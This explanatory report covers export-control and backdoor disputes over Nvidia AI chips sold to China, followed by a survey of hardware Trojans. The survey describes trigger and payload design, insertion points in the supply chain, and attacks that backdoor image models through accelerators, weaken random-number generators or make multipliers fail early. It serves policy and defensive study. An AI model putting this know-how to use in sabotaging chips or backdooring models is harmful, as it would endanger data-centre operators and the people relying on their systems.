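The Chip Security Act would make location checks mandatory. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 in March 2026.

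The committee's version of the bill is more flexible than the tracking mandate it is often described as. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable." It could be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure. Ping-based verification and periodic audits at the buyer's site would both qualify, and the Commerce Department would choose among the options.

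Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, argues that an audit that is only "periodic" might give the owner enough warning to move equipment in or out. She wants random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. Advance warning matters more if the Commerce Department chooses audits over pings, since a data centre expecting a visit could borrow servers to replace the missing ones. Inspectors who checked each GPU's signature, rather than just counting machines, would notice the substitution. Rehman also thinks a year is too long and notes that the original bill had shorter deadlines.

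The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on the plan to include it with two other bills on exports to China. The House passed its defence bill that month. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiators had agreed for both chambers.

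The Chip Security Act is in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Scott had cleared the way by approving all three measures shortly before he opened the Senate hearing. As of 9 December, Congress was expected to pass the defence bill within days. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful lobbying campaign, with White House support, to remove another chip bill from that year's defence bill.

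### Objections from industry and the supporters' replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The case for infeasibility is weaker now that Nvidia requires some of its customers to prove where their GPUs are. It remains untested whether such checks can withstand an owner who tries to defeat them.

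Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little unless one also knows who is using it. Pings cannot show who is using a chip, but they can still be useful against smuggling across borders. If a GPU registered in Singapore were in Shenzhen, investigators could see that something had gone wrong without knowing who was using it.

The article also argues that tracking would create new security threats. A location check adds code that must accept messages from outside, and a mistake in that code could give an attacker a way into the GPU. A central database of chip locations could also show a spy where a country's largest AI data centres are and how quickly they are growing.

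The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that supports the bill, replies that ping-based software would reveal only a chip's approximate region, not which models a GPU was training or what data it was processing. The organisation adds that data-centre operators already monitor each GPU's power use and temperature, and that companies such as Nvidia collect operational data far more revealing than location. It also says that ping-based checks do not create backdoors or kill switches.

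In the exchange itself, the server sends a random number and receives a signature, and neither contains the owner's data or a command to switch anything off. The database could also be limited to recording whether a chip had passed, with the timings deleted.

The owner still has to trust that the firmware does nothing else. Anyone who runs an Nvidia GPU already depends on Nvidia's closed firmware, so a location check adds little risk. Nvidia could ease concern about the software by publishing the code that handles the pings. But the committee's definition also covers mechanisms built into hardware, which outsiders would find harder to examine and could not remove.

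## The dispute over backdoors in Nvidia chips sold to China

Chinese officials objected to location checks long before any became mandatory, and suspected that Nvidia's chips could already do much more than report their position. Their complaint concerned the H20, which the Trump administration had blocked from sale to China in April 2025 and allowed again in July. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that Nvidia then expected to sell hundreds of thousands more. The dispute began about two weeks later.

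### The summons of 31 July 2025

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, called Nvidia in to explain the "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20. According to the translation of its notice in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC said that serious security problems had recently come to light in Nvidia's chips, but it did not identify any. It noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking and location functions. It also cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

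The CAC was right about the lawmakers. In May, Senator Tom Cotton had proposed compulsory location checks on export-controlled AI chips, according to Deutsche Welle's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*, and two congressmen had introduced the Chip Security Act in the House. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the week before the summons, told officials to explore location features on advanced chips. But these were only proposals, and the passage in the plan did not mention disabling anything. One of the congressmen, Bill Foster, had said that the technical tools existed to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. The CAC may have had remarks like this in mind, but a function can be technically possible without being in any chip on sale.

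The regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation and "relevant proof materials," according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). It acted under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. A summons is not normally a penalty under those laws, and Geopolitechs put the largest likely fine at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The greater danger for Nvidia was that the CAC might open a formal security review and end the company's sales to state bodies.

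The notice contained no test results, no code and no description of how a backdoor might work. The CAC does not appear to have published any of these since, so outside researchers have had no evidence to check. By contrast, the academics who extracted attestation keys from Intel processors in 2025 published their method.

Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned about foreign chips and devices in general. It said manufacturers might use hidden functions to switch on cameras and microphones or to collect data. An H20 has no camera or microphone, but it could process sensitive data. The ministry suggested that people in key confidential positions use Chinese chips and operating systems.

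### Nvidia's reply and the Clipper Chip

Nvidia immediately denied that its chips had backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them." It gave its reasons in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* attributes to David Reber, the company's chief security officer. Reber was addressing American politicians as well as Chinese customers, since some people in Washington wanted Nvidia to add kill switches. He argued that criminals and hostile states would eventually exploit any access deliberately built into the chips, no matter who had asked for it.

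His main example was the Clipper Chip, which the American government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy of it. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and decrypt a suspect's calls. Few customers wanted such a chip, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

Reber wrote that researchers had found flaws that might let malicious people tamper with the system. The best-known flaw instead let users keep the Clipper Chip's strong encryption while preventing the government from listening, as the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed in 1994. The chip confirmed that each call carried the data investigators needed by using a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. Because users could get around this check, the chip did not reliably expose the people it was meant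 to catch, and it also drove away honest customers.

This is a good argument against building a kill switch into every exported GPU. Thieves and spies would want the shutdown codes, and foreign customers would look for other suppliers. It is weaker evidence that no backdoor exists, because the government announced the Clipper Chip publicly and customers could refuse it. The case of Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer of cipher machines, is closer to what Beijing says it fears. In 2020, The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged machines it sold to foreign governments, which kept buying them for decades.

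Nvidia has far more to lose from exposure than Crypto AG had, which is a reason to believe its denial. But a few employees, or an intelligence agency with access to the company's signing keys, could add a backdoor without the executives who made the denial knowing. Reber named "independent validation" as part of good security practice, but he cited no outside test of the H20.

### What "backdoor" can mean

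The word "backdoor" covers several things that a buyer would need to investigate separately. Nvidia's data-centre products collect diagnostic data and depend on Nvidia's software, but nobody has publicly shown that they contain a remote kill switch or a means of covert access.

Nvidia's GPUs measure their own temperature, power use and memory errors, and operators read this diagnostic data, or telemetry, with Nvidia's tools. Reber defended diagnostics and bug reporting done "with the user's knowledge and consent." A GPU normally has no internet connection of its own, so data can leave the building only through the equipment around it. A buyer can record the outgoing traffic and look for unexpected destinations. Encryption would hide a message's contents but not the fact that a machine had sent it. The buyer could also block outside connections altogether. If some stay open, however, monitoring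 cannot rule out small amounts of data hidden in legitimate traffic.

Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for proving where GPUs are. This makes its emphasis on consent less reassuring, because customers who must accept monitoring to get chips have little choice.

Dependence on the vendor is harder to avoid. An owner needs Nvidia's driver to use the GPU normally, and Nvidia has published the source code for part of the Linux version. The owner cannot replace the closed firmware, because the GPU accepts only versions that Nvidia has signed. A cautious buyer can test each update on an isolated machine and check that every server runs identical files, but refusing updates indefinitely would leave known flaws unrepaired. Nvidia could withhold an update, or sign a harmful one under government orders, without secret circuitry.

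A remote kill switch would let someone else disable a GPU even if its owner had refused every update. GPUs already have firmware that controls their power and clock speed, so engineers could probably build such a switch. A buyer can test whether a GPU needs outside permission to run by operating it for months with no outside connection. If it stopped for no apparent reason, the buyer would have grounds for suspicion. If it kept going, it might still contain a timer set for longer than the trial, or a switch that responds to a command hidden in ordinary data. If that command were one particular 128-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

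The smuggling cases provide weak evidence against a kill switch. No one is known to have remotely disabled the Nvidia accelerators that smugglers took into China. The trackers that American investigators hid in shipments would also have been unnecessary if the chips secretly reported their own location. But an intelligence agency with a kill switch might save it for a war rather than reveal it to stop smugglers.

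A deliberate backdoor could let someone read data or run commands without the owner noticing, but so could an ordinary programming mistake of the kind Nvidia regularly fixes. The CAC complained of both backdoors and vulnerabilities, and Nvidia denied only the backdoors. A backdoor and an accidental vulnerability may look identical in the code, because the difference is the programmer's intent. A buyer can hire specialists to study the firmware, attack the driver and watch for unexplained traffic, but they might be unable to tell whether a flaw they found was deliberate. Finding nothing would not rule out a backdoor either, since a hidden function could be inactive, or a fab could have put it into the circuitry, where a software inspection would miss it.

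### The American licence rule for the H200

In December 2025, with the H20 dispute unresolved, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the agency's policy from presuming it would refuse such exports to considering each application individually.

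The policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The H20, the chip in dispute, has a TPP of about 2,400, so the American government was now offering China a chip with more than six times as much processing power.

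The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders and that the chips are not for military use. Total exports of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States, measured by processing performance. The buyer must also secure its buildings and screen anyone who uses the chips over the internet, and BIS must receive a list of remote users from China and several other countries. Gibson Dunn's *The Trump Administration's New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026) warned that Chinese law might prevent buyers from handing over that list.

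An independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States, as follows.

1. The exporter chooses a laboratory with headquarters in the United States, no controlling Chinese owner and no financial interest in the sale beyond its testing fee.
2. The laboratory may select a representative sample from a batch instead of testing every chip.
3. It checks that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed do not exceed the figures in the licence application.
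4. The exporter sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS before shipping.

In a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described this as testing for "performance and security," but the regulation specifies only checks on the chips' capabilities, so a laboratory could comply without looking for a backdoor. The tests protect the United States against an exporter that ships faster chips than it declared, but they give a Chinese buyer almost no assurance about the chips' integrity. BIS can also disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason," so Beijing has little reason to regard the testers as neutral.

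Because the H200s must pass through the United States on their way to China, American agencies could also gain physical access to them. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe National Security Agency staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers and adding surveillance devices. No Chinese official appears to have publicly said that the H200 tests could allow tampering, but that concern would be reasonable.

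If someone intercepted an H200 and altered its firmware, attestation would reveal the change unless they had Nvidia's signing keys. It would not detect a device added elsewhere in the server.

### Beijing's limits on purchases

Chinese officials began discouraging companies from buying the H20 within weeks of the summons over the chip. They sent notices to a range of companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance most strongly discouraged state enterprises and private companies from using the chip for government or national security work.

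In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects closer to completion.

Private companies needed permission from both governments to buy H200s. By May 2026 the United States had licensed sales to about ten firms, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The commission approved so few that Jensen Huang told investors Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports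 to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior American trade official, said in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

That month Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" for Chinese AI companies without giving up its goal of self-sufficiency. In August the Financial Times reported the first substantial deliveries, of about 10,000 H200s each to ByteDance and Tencent. American licences allowed each company up to 100,000. According to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), Beijing wanted the rest kept outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers, and regulators said companies could ship them to Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Hong Kong lacked the electricity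 to run them.

About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of them, unless that figure was much too high. It reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would pay for only 96,000 H200s at an assumed $25,000 each.

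On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200s and related chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether sales would resume. Huang, who had resigned the week before, returned as chief executive on 23 November. *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reported that Chinese state-backed media were again calling for technological self-reliance, while the American government was tightening limits on China's access to chips.

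### The Micron precedent

Nvidia had reason to fear a formal review because Micron, the American memory manufacturer, had failed one. The CAC began reviewing Micron's products on 31 March 2023, saying that it wanted to protect the supply chain for critical information infrastructure. On 21 May it ruled that they had failed, citing serious security problems, but it did not publish the technical findings.

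The ruling applied to operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises. Some had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains, and companies outside the ruling's scope also became wary of buying them, according to Geopolitechs. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because its business there had not recovered.

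A memory chip can corrupt the data it stores, but it cannot contact anyone outside the server by itself, so the alleged danger needed more explanation than the CAC gave. The United States had imposed severe restrictions on Chinese chipmakers a few months earlier, and many observers saw the ruling as retaliation. The CAC was willing to exclude an American supplier without publishing its evidence, though it may have had some.

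An accusation against a chipmaker does not automatically lead to a government review. An officially backed Chinese cybersecurity association called for a review of Intel in 2024, but the government had taken no substantial action as of July 2025. The Cybersecurity Review Office needs approval from the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission to start a review on the government's own initiative. No such review of Nvidia appears to have begun. Private notices and import approvals have given Beijing more flexibility than a public ruling that Nvidia's chips were unsafe, which would have been awkward to reverse when Chinese AI companies needed H200s.

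### Security or protection for Chinese chipmakers

Chinese officials had reason to worry about security. American politicians were openly discussing new functions for exported chips, and Chinese buyers could not inspect Nvidia's closed firmware. The guidance against the H20 was also strictest for government and national security work, where a backdoor would do the most harm. The lack of published evidence of a backdoor does not prove that the concern was insincere. Section 5949, the coming American ban on federal purchases of certain Chinese chips, does not require such evidence either.

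The timing and the way Beijing has controlled imports suggest an economic motive as well. After the US government allowed H20 sales again, Trump cabinet members Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick publicly called the chip outdated and said selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. This gave Beijing a commercial reason to discourage purchases. In 2026 the planning agency, not the internet regulator, decided who could import H200s. Jacob Feldgoise, the Georgetown researcher, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

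The August deliveries are especially hard to reconcile with a fear of spying. ByteDance and Tencent hold data on hundreds of millions of Chinese users. If officials believed an H200 could send that data abroad, they had little reason to let each company install 10,000 of them, unless the companies agreed to isolate the chips. Beijing has not announced any such condition.

A limit on the number of imported chips makes more sense as protection against a sudden loss of computing power. A company that ran most of its work on Chinese chips could continue after a remote shutdown of its H200s, and the same policy would bring orders to Huawei and other domestic suppliers. The limit would help even if no kill switch existed, because the United States can also cut off replacements, software support and sales, as it did with H20 sales in April 2025. Industrial policy and fear of dependence therefore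 explain the import limits better than a known flaw in the chips, while security is the more likely reason for the strict guidance on government work. No public evidence supports the CAC's claim that the H20 already contains a backdoor.

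## Hidden circuits inserted during design or manufacture

Nvidia could unknowingly sell a chip with a backdoor if someone else in the supply chain had altered the circuitry. The owner could not remove such an alteration, called a hardware Trojan, with an update. Researchers have demonstrated many hardware Trojans, but nobody has publicly confirmed that a fab ever put one into a chip for sale.

### Trigger and payload

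A typical hardware Trojan has a trigger and a payload. The trigger activates the payload when it detects a rare condition, such as a particular number, an unusual series of events or the passing of a set time. The payload does the harm, for example by switching off a security check.

Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a processor might receive, so a hidden circuit triggered by a rare enough condition will almost never activate during testing. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a trade-off in which a more elaborate trigger hides better during tests but needs more circuitry, which makes it easier to find with a microscope or by measuring the chip's power use. Much of the research has looked for ways to avoid this trade-off.

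### Who would have to take part

Rekhi and colleagues conclude that an attacker can insert a Trojan circuit only before packaging, either during design, when the designer adds circuit blocks bought from other companies, or during manufacture. After packaging, the die's circuits are fixed, but an attacker can still alter firmware or add parts to the server.

| Entry point | Who would have to take part | Main difficulty |
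|---|---|---|
| Bought-in circuit block | An engineer at the supplier | The chip designer decides how to connect the block |
| Design software | A programmer at the software company, or an intruder who alters the designer's copy | The software has to recognise a suitable target in a design its programmer may never have seen |
| Layout file in transit | An interceptor, or one person with access to the foundry's files | The file shows shapes without explaining what they do, and the designer keeps the original |
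| Masks | Someone who prepares or makes the masks | New wiring usually means changing several masks consistently |
| Fab | Process engineers, and probably colleagues who would notice unusual settings | Without an altered mask, a change affects transistors all over the wafer |

One person may therefore be enough at several of these points, like the lone foundry employee whom Dorschel and colleagues consider.

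A supplier of circuit blocks could also omit a security check instead of adding a hidden circuit. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan et al., 2026) simulated part of NVDLA, Nvidia's published accelerator design. The module that receives commands accepted all 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission, and the simulation showed it passing 30 of them to other parts of the accelerator. This may be harmless in a finished chip, because the designer can put the check elsewhere. But a supplier that omitted a necessary check on purpose could easily call it a mistake.

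Collusion makes a Trojan harder to catch. Rekhi and colleagues rate the threat at 10 out of 10 if people in design, integration and manufacturing all work together. The rating falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. These ratings only rank the combinations and don't measure how much more dangerous one is than another. The designer matters most because someone who knows the circuit can choose a trigger that testing is unlikely to set off. Colluding attackers could also insert more Trojans, which raises the chance that at least one escapes detection.

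Since 2013, researchers have described Trojans that add no circuitry. Rekhi and colleagues therefore underrate the threat from manufacturers, which they consider less dangerous partly because a manufacturer would have to add circuitry to a finished layout, where an inspector might see it.

### Three demonstrations on ordinary processors

Early Trojans each did one fixed thing, such as leaking the key from an encryption circuit. In 2008, King, Tucek and colleagues showed in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* that a small addition could let an attacker run almost any software. They made two modifications to Leon3, an open-source processor with about 1.8 million logic gates.

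In one version, 959 extra gates made the processor stop protecting the operating system's memory from other programs when a chosen sequence of bytes appeared. The other version had 1,341 extra gates, an increase of about 0.08%, and could run a program hidden from the operating system. The team used it to log in to a Linux computer with a password they had picked. The computer ran about 13% slower if the hidden program stayed active, but negligibly slower if the program removed itself after use.

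King and colleagues ran the processor on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and did not manufacture a chip of their own. They tested a password-stealing attack only in a simulator. Their method requires access to the design's source code. The larger modification added 117 lines, about 1% of the code, so a careful reviewer would have a better chance of noticing it in the source code than among the finished chip's gates.

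*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), an extended version of a 2013 conference paper, describes an attack better suited to a foundry. Manufacturers add traces of other elements to silicon, a process called doping, to control how each region conducts electricity. By changing the doping in a few transistors, a foundry could permanently fix a circuit's output at 0 or 1 while leaving every transistor and wire where the designer had put it.

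The team applied this to a random-number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use random numbers as encryption keys. The genuine generator produces 128-bit numbers, so an attacker has 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try. The altered version the team tested had 32 bits of real randomness, or about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to search.

The output still looked random to anyone who didn't know the fixed values, because the generator scrambles its numbers with a strong cipher. It passed NIST's statistical tests, and Becker and colleagues explained how an attacker could choose the fixed values so that the generator's built-in self-test would pass too. This Trojan needs no trigger because it can stay active all the time without anyone noticing. The team only simulated this Trojan and a second one, which leaked an encryption circuit's key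 through the circuit's power use.

Yang and colleagues had a chip made, which they called the first openly malicious processor. They needed a physical chip because their trigger combined digital signals with stored electrical charge, and existing design tools could not fully simulate the two together. The trigger is a capacitor, a component that stores charge, which gains a little each time a particular wire switches and then slowly loses it. Ordinary programs rarely switch that wire, so the capacitor stays almost empty. An attacker's program switches it rapidly until the capacitor holds enough charge to flip the bit that records whether a program has full control of the processor.

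A conventional digital version of this trigger took 91 cells, while the analog one could fit into a single added gate. The analog trigger measured 6.4 by 2 micrometres, and the attack occupied less than 0.08% of a 65-nanometre chip. The trigger worked in all ten chips tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and none of five ordinary programs set it off. It used an estimated half a microwatt at most, less than the normal variation in measurements of the chip's power use.

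Yang and colleagues' processor was far simpler than an AI accelerator. They had also produced the layout themselves, so they knew which wire and which bit to choose. A foundry employee would have to work this out from the layout file. Yang and colleagues thought this would be harder but possible with existing software.

### Attacks aimed at AI accelerators

More recent work exploits the way accelerators run AI models. An attacker can tamper with an image-recognition model so that it gives a wrong answer whenever a picture contains a secret mark. Defenders have tools that search models for such tampering. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that avoids those tools by splitting the tampering between the model and the chip.

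In this scheme, the attacker adjusts up to three of the model's neurons, the small calculating units that make up the network. These neurons produce unusually large values when a picture contains the mark, but the model on its own still identifies the picture correctly. A Trojan in the accelerator detects the large values and changes the model's final scores so that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer.

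The tests used four standard image collections, including one of traffic signs. On a clean chip, no more than 0.6% of marked pictures produced the attacker's answer. With the Trojan present, the single-neuron version of the attack succeeded every time. The adjustments lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 2.6%.

Amgain and colleagues estimated the Trojan's size using design software and a 45-nanometre cell library, without making a chip. They found that it could add as little as 0.01% to the area and power use. They call it undetectable, but they inferred this from its size and did not try any hardware tests. They considered only specialised chips for small devices and excluded commercial GPUs.

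The attack would be much harder on a data-centre GPU. The attacker would have to alter the customer's model and, if the accelerator runs many models, make sure the part of the chip with the Trojan processes the adjusted neurons. TSMC controls neither the models that run on Nvidia's GPUs nor the software that distributes the work, so a TSMC employee would need accomplices with access to both.

Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, proposed a cruder attack that a foundry or a supplier of circuit blocks could carry out alone. Swapping an adder's inputs doesn't change the sum, but it can change which transistors are stressed longest. By swapping input wires in a multiplier's adders, an attacker can make a few transistors wear out early. The attack needs no extra circuitry, and every calculation is correct when the chip is new.

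In simulations of a 22-nanometre process, rewiring the slowest path through an 8-bit multiplier added 29% to its delay after four years in one design and 48% in another, compared with natural ageing. Manufacturers leave a safety margin for ageing, so models remained accurate at first. Once the delay exceeded that margin, some multiplications finished too late and gave wrong results. After four years, accuracy had fallen by an average of 51% for image-recognition networks and 14% for transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. The worst loss was 64%.

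No one has tested this on a manufactured chip either. The transformer in the simulations was BERT, a small language model from 2018, and its only task was to classify sentences as positive or negative. An attacker could not choose when the chips would fail. An operator who noticed the errors could replace the accelerators or lower their clock speed, which would give the slow multipliers more time to finish.

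### The Actel chip

Researchers often cite the ProASIC3 as a real example of a backdoor in silicon. The chip is an FPGA from Actel, an American company that Microsemi, another American chipmaker, bought in 2010. *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) reported undocumented functions behind the chip's test port. The functions were built into the silicon, not loaded as firmware.

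A secret key protected these functions, and the researchers extracted it by analysing the chip's electrical activity. In statements quoted in Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012), they said anyone with the key could disable or reprogram a chip even if the customer had locked it. They also said the same key worked on every ProASIC3 chip and on three related product lines.

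After an early draft leaked in May 2012, blogs and news sites reported that Chinese manufacturers had put backdoors in American chips. Skorobogatov replied on the University of Cambridge's *Research project* page that the papers contained no such claim.

Microsemi denied that it had designed any feature to bypass a customer's security. According to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, it acknowledged an internal test facility but said it was disabled in every chip it shipped, and that nobody could enter it on a customer's programmed chip without the customer's passcode. The company told SecurityWeek it could neither confirm nor deny the findings because the researchers had not given it the technical details or access to their equipment. It also pointed out that the attack required a physical connection to the chip.

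The two sides disagreed about whether the customer's passcode protected the test functions. If one secret key could bypass the passcode, the chip had a backdoor, whatever the functions were for. But a fab almost certainly did not add the functions. Microsemi recognised them as its own, and Skorobogatov (2012) noted in a talk about the findings that chipmakers often include undocumented functions for testing and debugging.

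### Supermicro and the public record

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published *The Big Hack*, which alleged that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro. Citing unnamed officials and company insiders, the article said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all issued detailed denials. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt those denials, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the same of Apple's and Amazon's.

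Supermicro hired an outside firm, which examined samples of its boards and reported finding no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its story and published further allegations in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board, which is a serious weakness in the story because thousands of servers were supposedly affected. Even if the story were true, it would involve an extra component added during board assembly, not a change inside a die.

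Governments have tampered with equipment in other ways. King and colleagues mention that Soviet agents intercepted typewriters bound for the American embassy in Moscow and modified them so that they could read what the staff typed. But Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that there had been no reports of hardware Trojans in practice, and no public case of a fab inserting one appears to have emerged since.

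This is only weak evidence that no such Trojan exists, because laboratories rarely examine chips closely enough to find one. A government that found one might also keep it secret to watch the attacker or use the Trojan itself.

### What a Trojan could do in an accelerator

The simplest payload would make the accelerator fail. A timer could trigger the failure without an outside signal, but the attacker would have to choose the date before the chip was made. A Trojan triggered by a signal would be more useful in a crisis, but the signal would have to reach the right circuit. A chatbot user controls the words in a prompt but not the exact numbers that reach the GPU's multipliers, because software first converts the text to numbers and combines them with the model's own values.

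Corrupting results at random would be almost as easy as causing a failure. It could ruin long training runs, but operators already look for faulty GPUs and would notice if many began producing errors. Repeating a calculation on a second GPU might not reveal the cause, because a Trojan in the masks could make both GPUs produce the same error. Making a model give one particular wrong answer would be much harder. The foundry finishes a chip long before anyone knows which models the chip will run, so HAMLOCK has to alter the model as well.

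Hasan and colleagues list a model's parameters and intermediate results among the valuable data an accelerator holds. A Trojan would have difficulty leaking them because it would have to hide them in the server's normal traffic or in a physical signal such as power use. If it could send 1,000 bits a second unnoticed, it would take about 250 years to leak a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters, but only about a quarter of a second to leak a 256-bit encryption key.

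Keys are therefore the more realistic target. An attacker might not need to send them out. If a foundry weakened the random-number generator in a GPU's root of trust, as Becker and colleagues did in simulation, someone who recorded the encrypted traffic could guess the keys later. The root of trust is also small and does the same job whichever model the GPU is running.

### What a foundry would risk

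TSMC's customers trust it to manufacture their most valuable designs faithfully. If one customer found a Trojan that TSMC's management had approved, all the others would have to suspect their own chips. Many could not switch foundries quickly, but they would have strong reason to try, and governments would probably help them.

The evidence would be hard to destroy, because thousands of altered dies would stay in other companies' data centres for years and TSMC could not erase the circuit with an update. Nvidia also has the original layout, so one thorough laboratory comparison could expose any added wires or transistors. A change to the doping would be harder to see. According to Yang and colleagues, finding one requires stripping the chip layer by layer and imaging all of it with an electron microscope.

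A Trojan in the masks would also be hard to limit to one country. The same masks produce dies for American and Chinese customers, so a foundry that wanted to sabotage Chinese data centres would put the same weakness into American ones, and anyone who discovered the trigger could use it. To sabotage only the Chinese ones, the foundry would need a second set of masks and a way to keep the two kinds of wafer apart, which would involve more employees.

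These risks would deter a company that wants to stay in business, but they matter less to a bribed employee or to a government that expects a war. A government would still have to insert the Trojan long before it knew when it might need it. Stealing the keys used to sign Nvidia's firmware, or tampering with servers on their way to a customer, could give it much of the same power sooner and let it choose its targets.

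## Inspecting and testing chips for hidden circuits

A Trojan inserted during design is in the design file, where the chip's designer can look for it before production. If a foundry employee inserts one, it exists only in the silicon, so an inspector has to test or photograph finished chips. No method catches every kind of Trojan, and the most thorough methods destroy the chip.

### Functional testing

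Manufacturers run functional tests on every chip to find defects such as broken wires, but these tests rarely set off a Trojan's trigger.

The odds that a test will trigger a hidden circuit depend on how rare the triggering condition is. A tester who tried a billion random numbers a second would need about four seconds on average to hit one particular 32-bit number, but nearly 600 years to hit a 64-bit one. Engineers can improve the odds by finding the internal signals that seldom change and choosing inputs to activate them, but this takes a lot of computing for a large design.

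Some Trojans never cause a chip to produce a wrong output. The weakened random-number generator that Becker and colleagues simulated passed statistical tests, and a circuit that leaks a key through its power use would still encrypt correctly. Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine functional and electrical tests because they are cheap and leave the chip intact, but only as a supplement to physical inspection.

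### Power and timing measurements

An added circuit draws some power even when idle, and connecting it to an existing wire slightly delays that wire's signals. An inspector can look for these effects by comparing a suspect chip with a "golden" chip, one known to be free of Trojans.

A golden chip is hard to get. One approach is to measure several chips, then dismantle them and photograph their circuits. If the photographs show nothing wrong, the earlier measurements become the reference for the rest of the shipment. This reference is reliable only if the photographs would reveal a Trojan. If the attacker altered the masks, every chip contains the Trojan, so none can serve as the reference. A designer could instead calculate the expected readings from the design, but doing so accurately is difficult.

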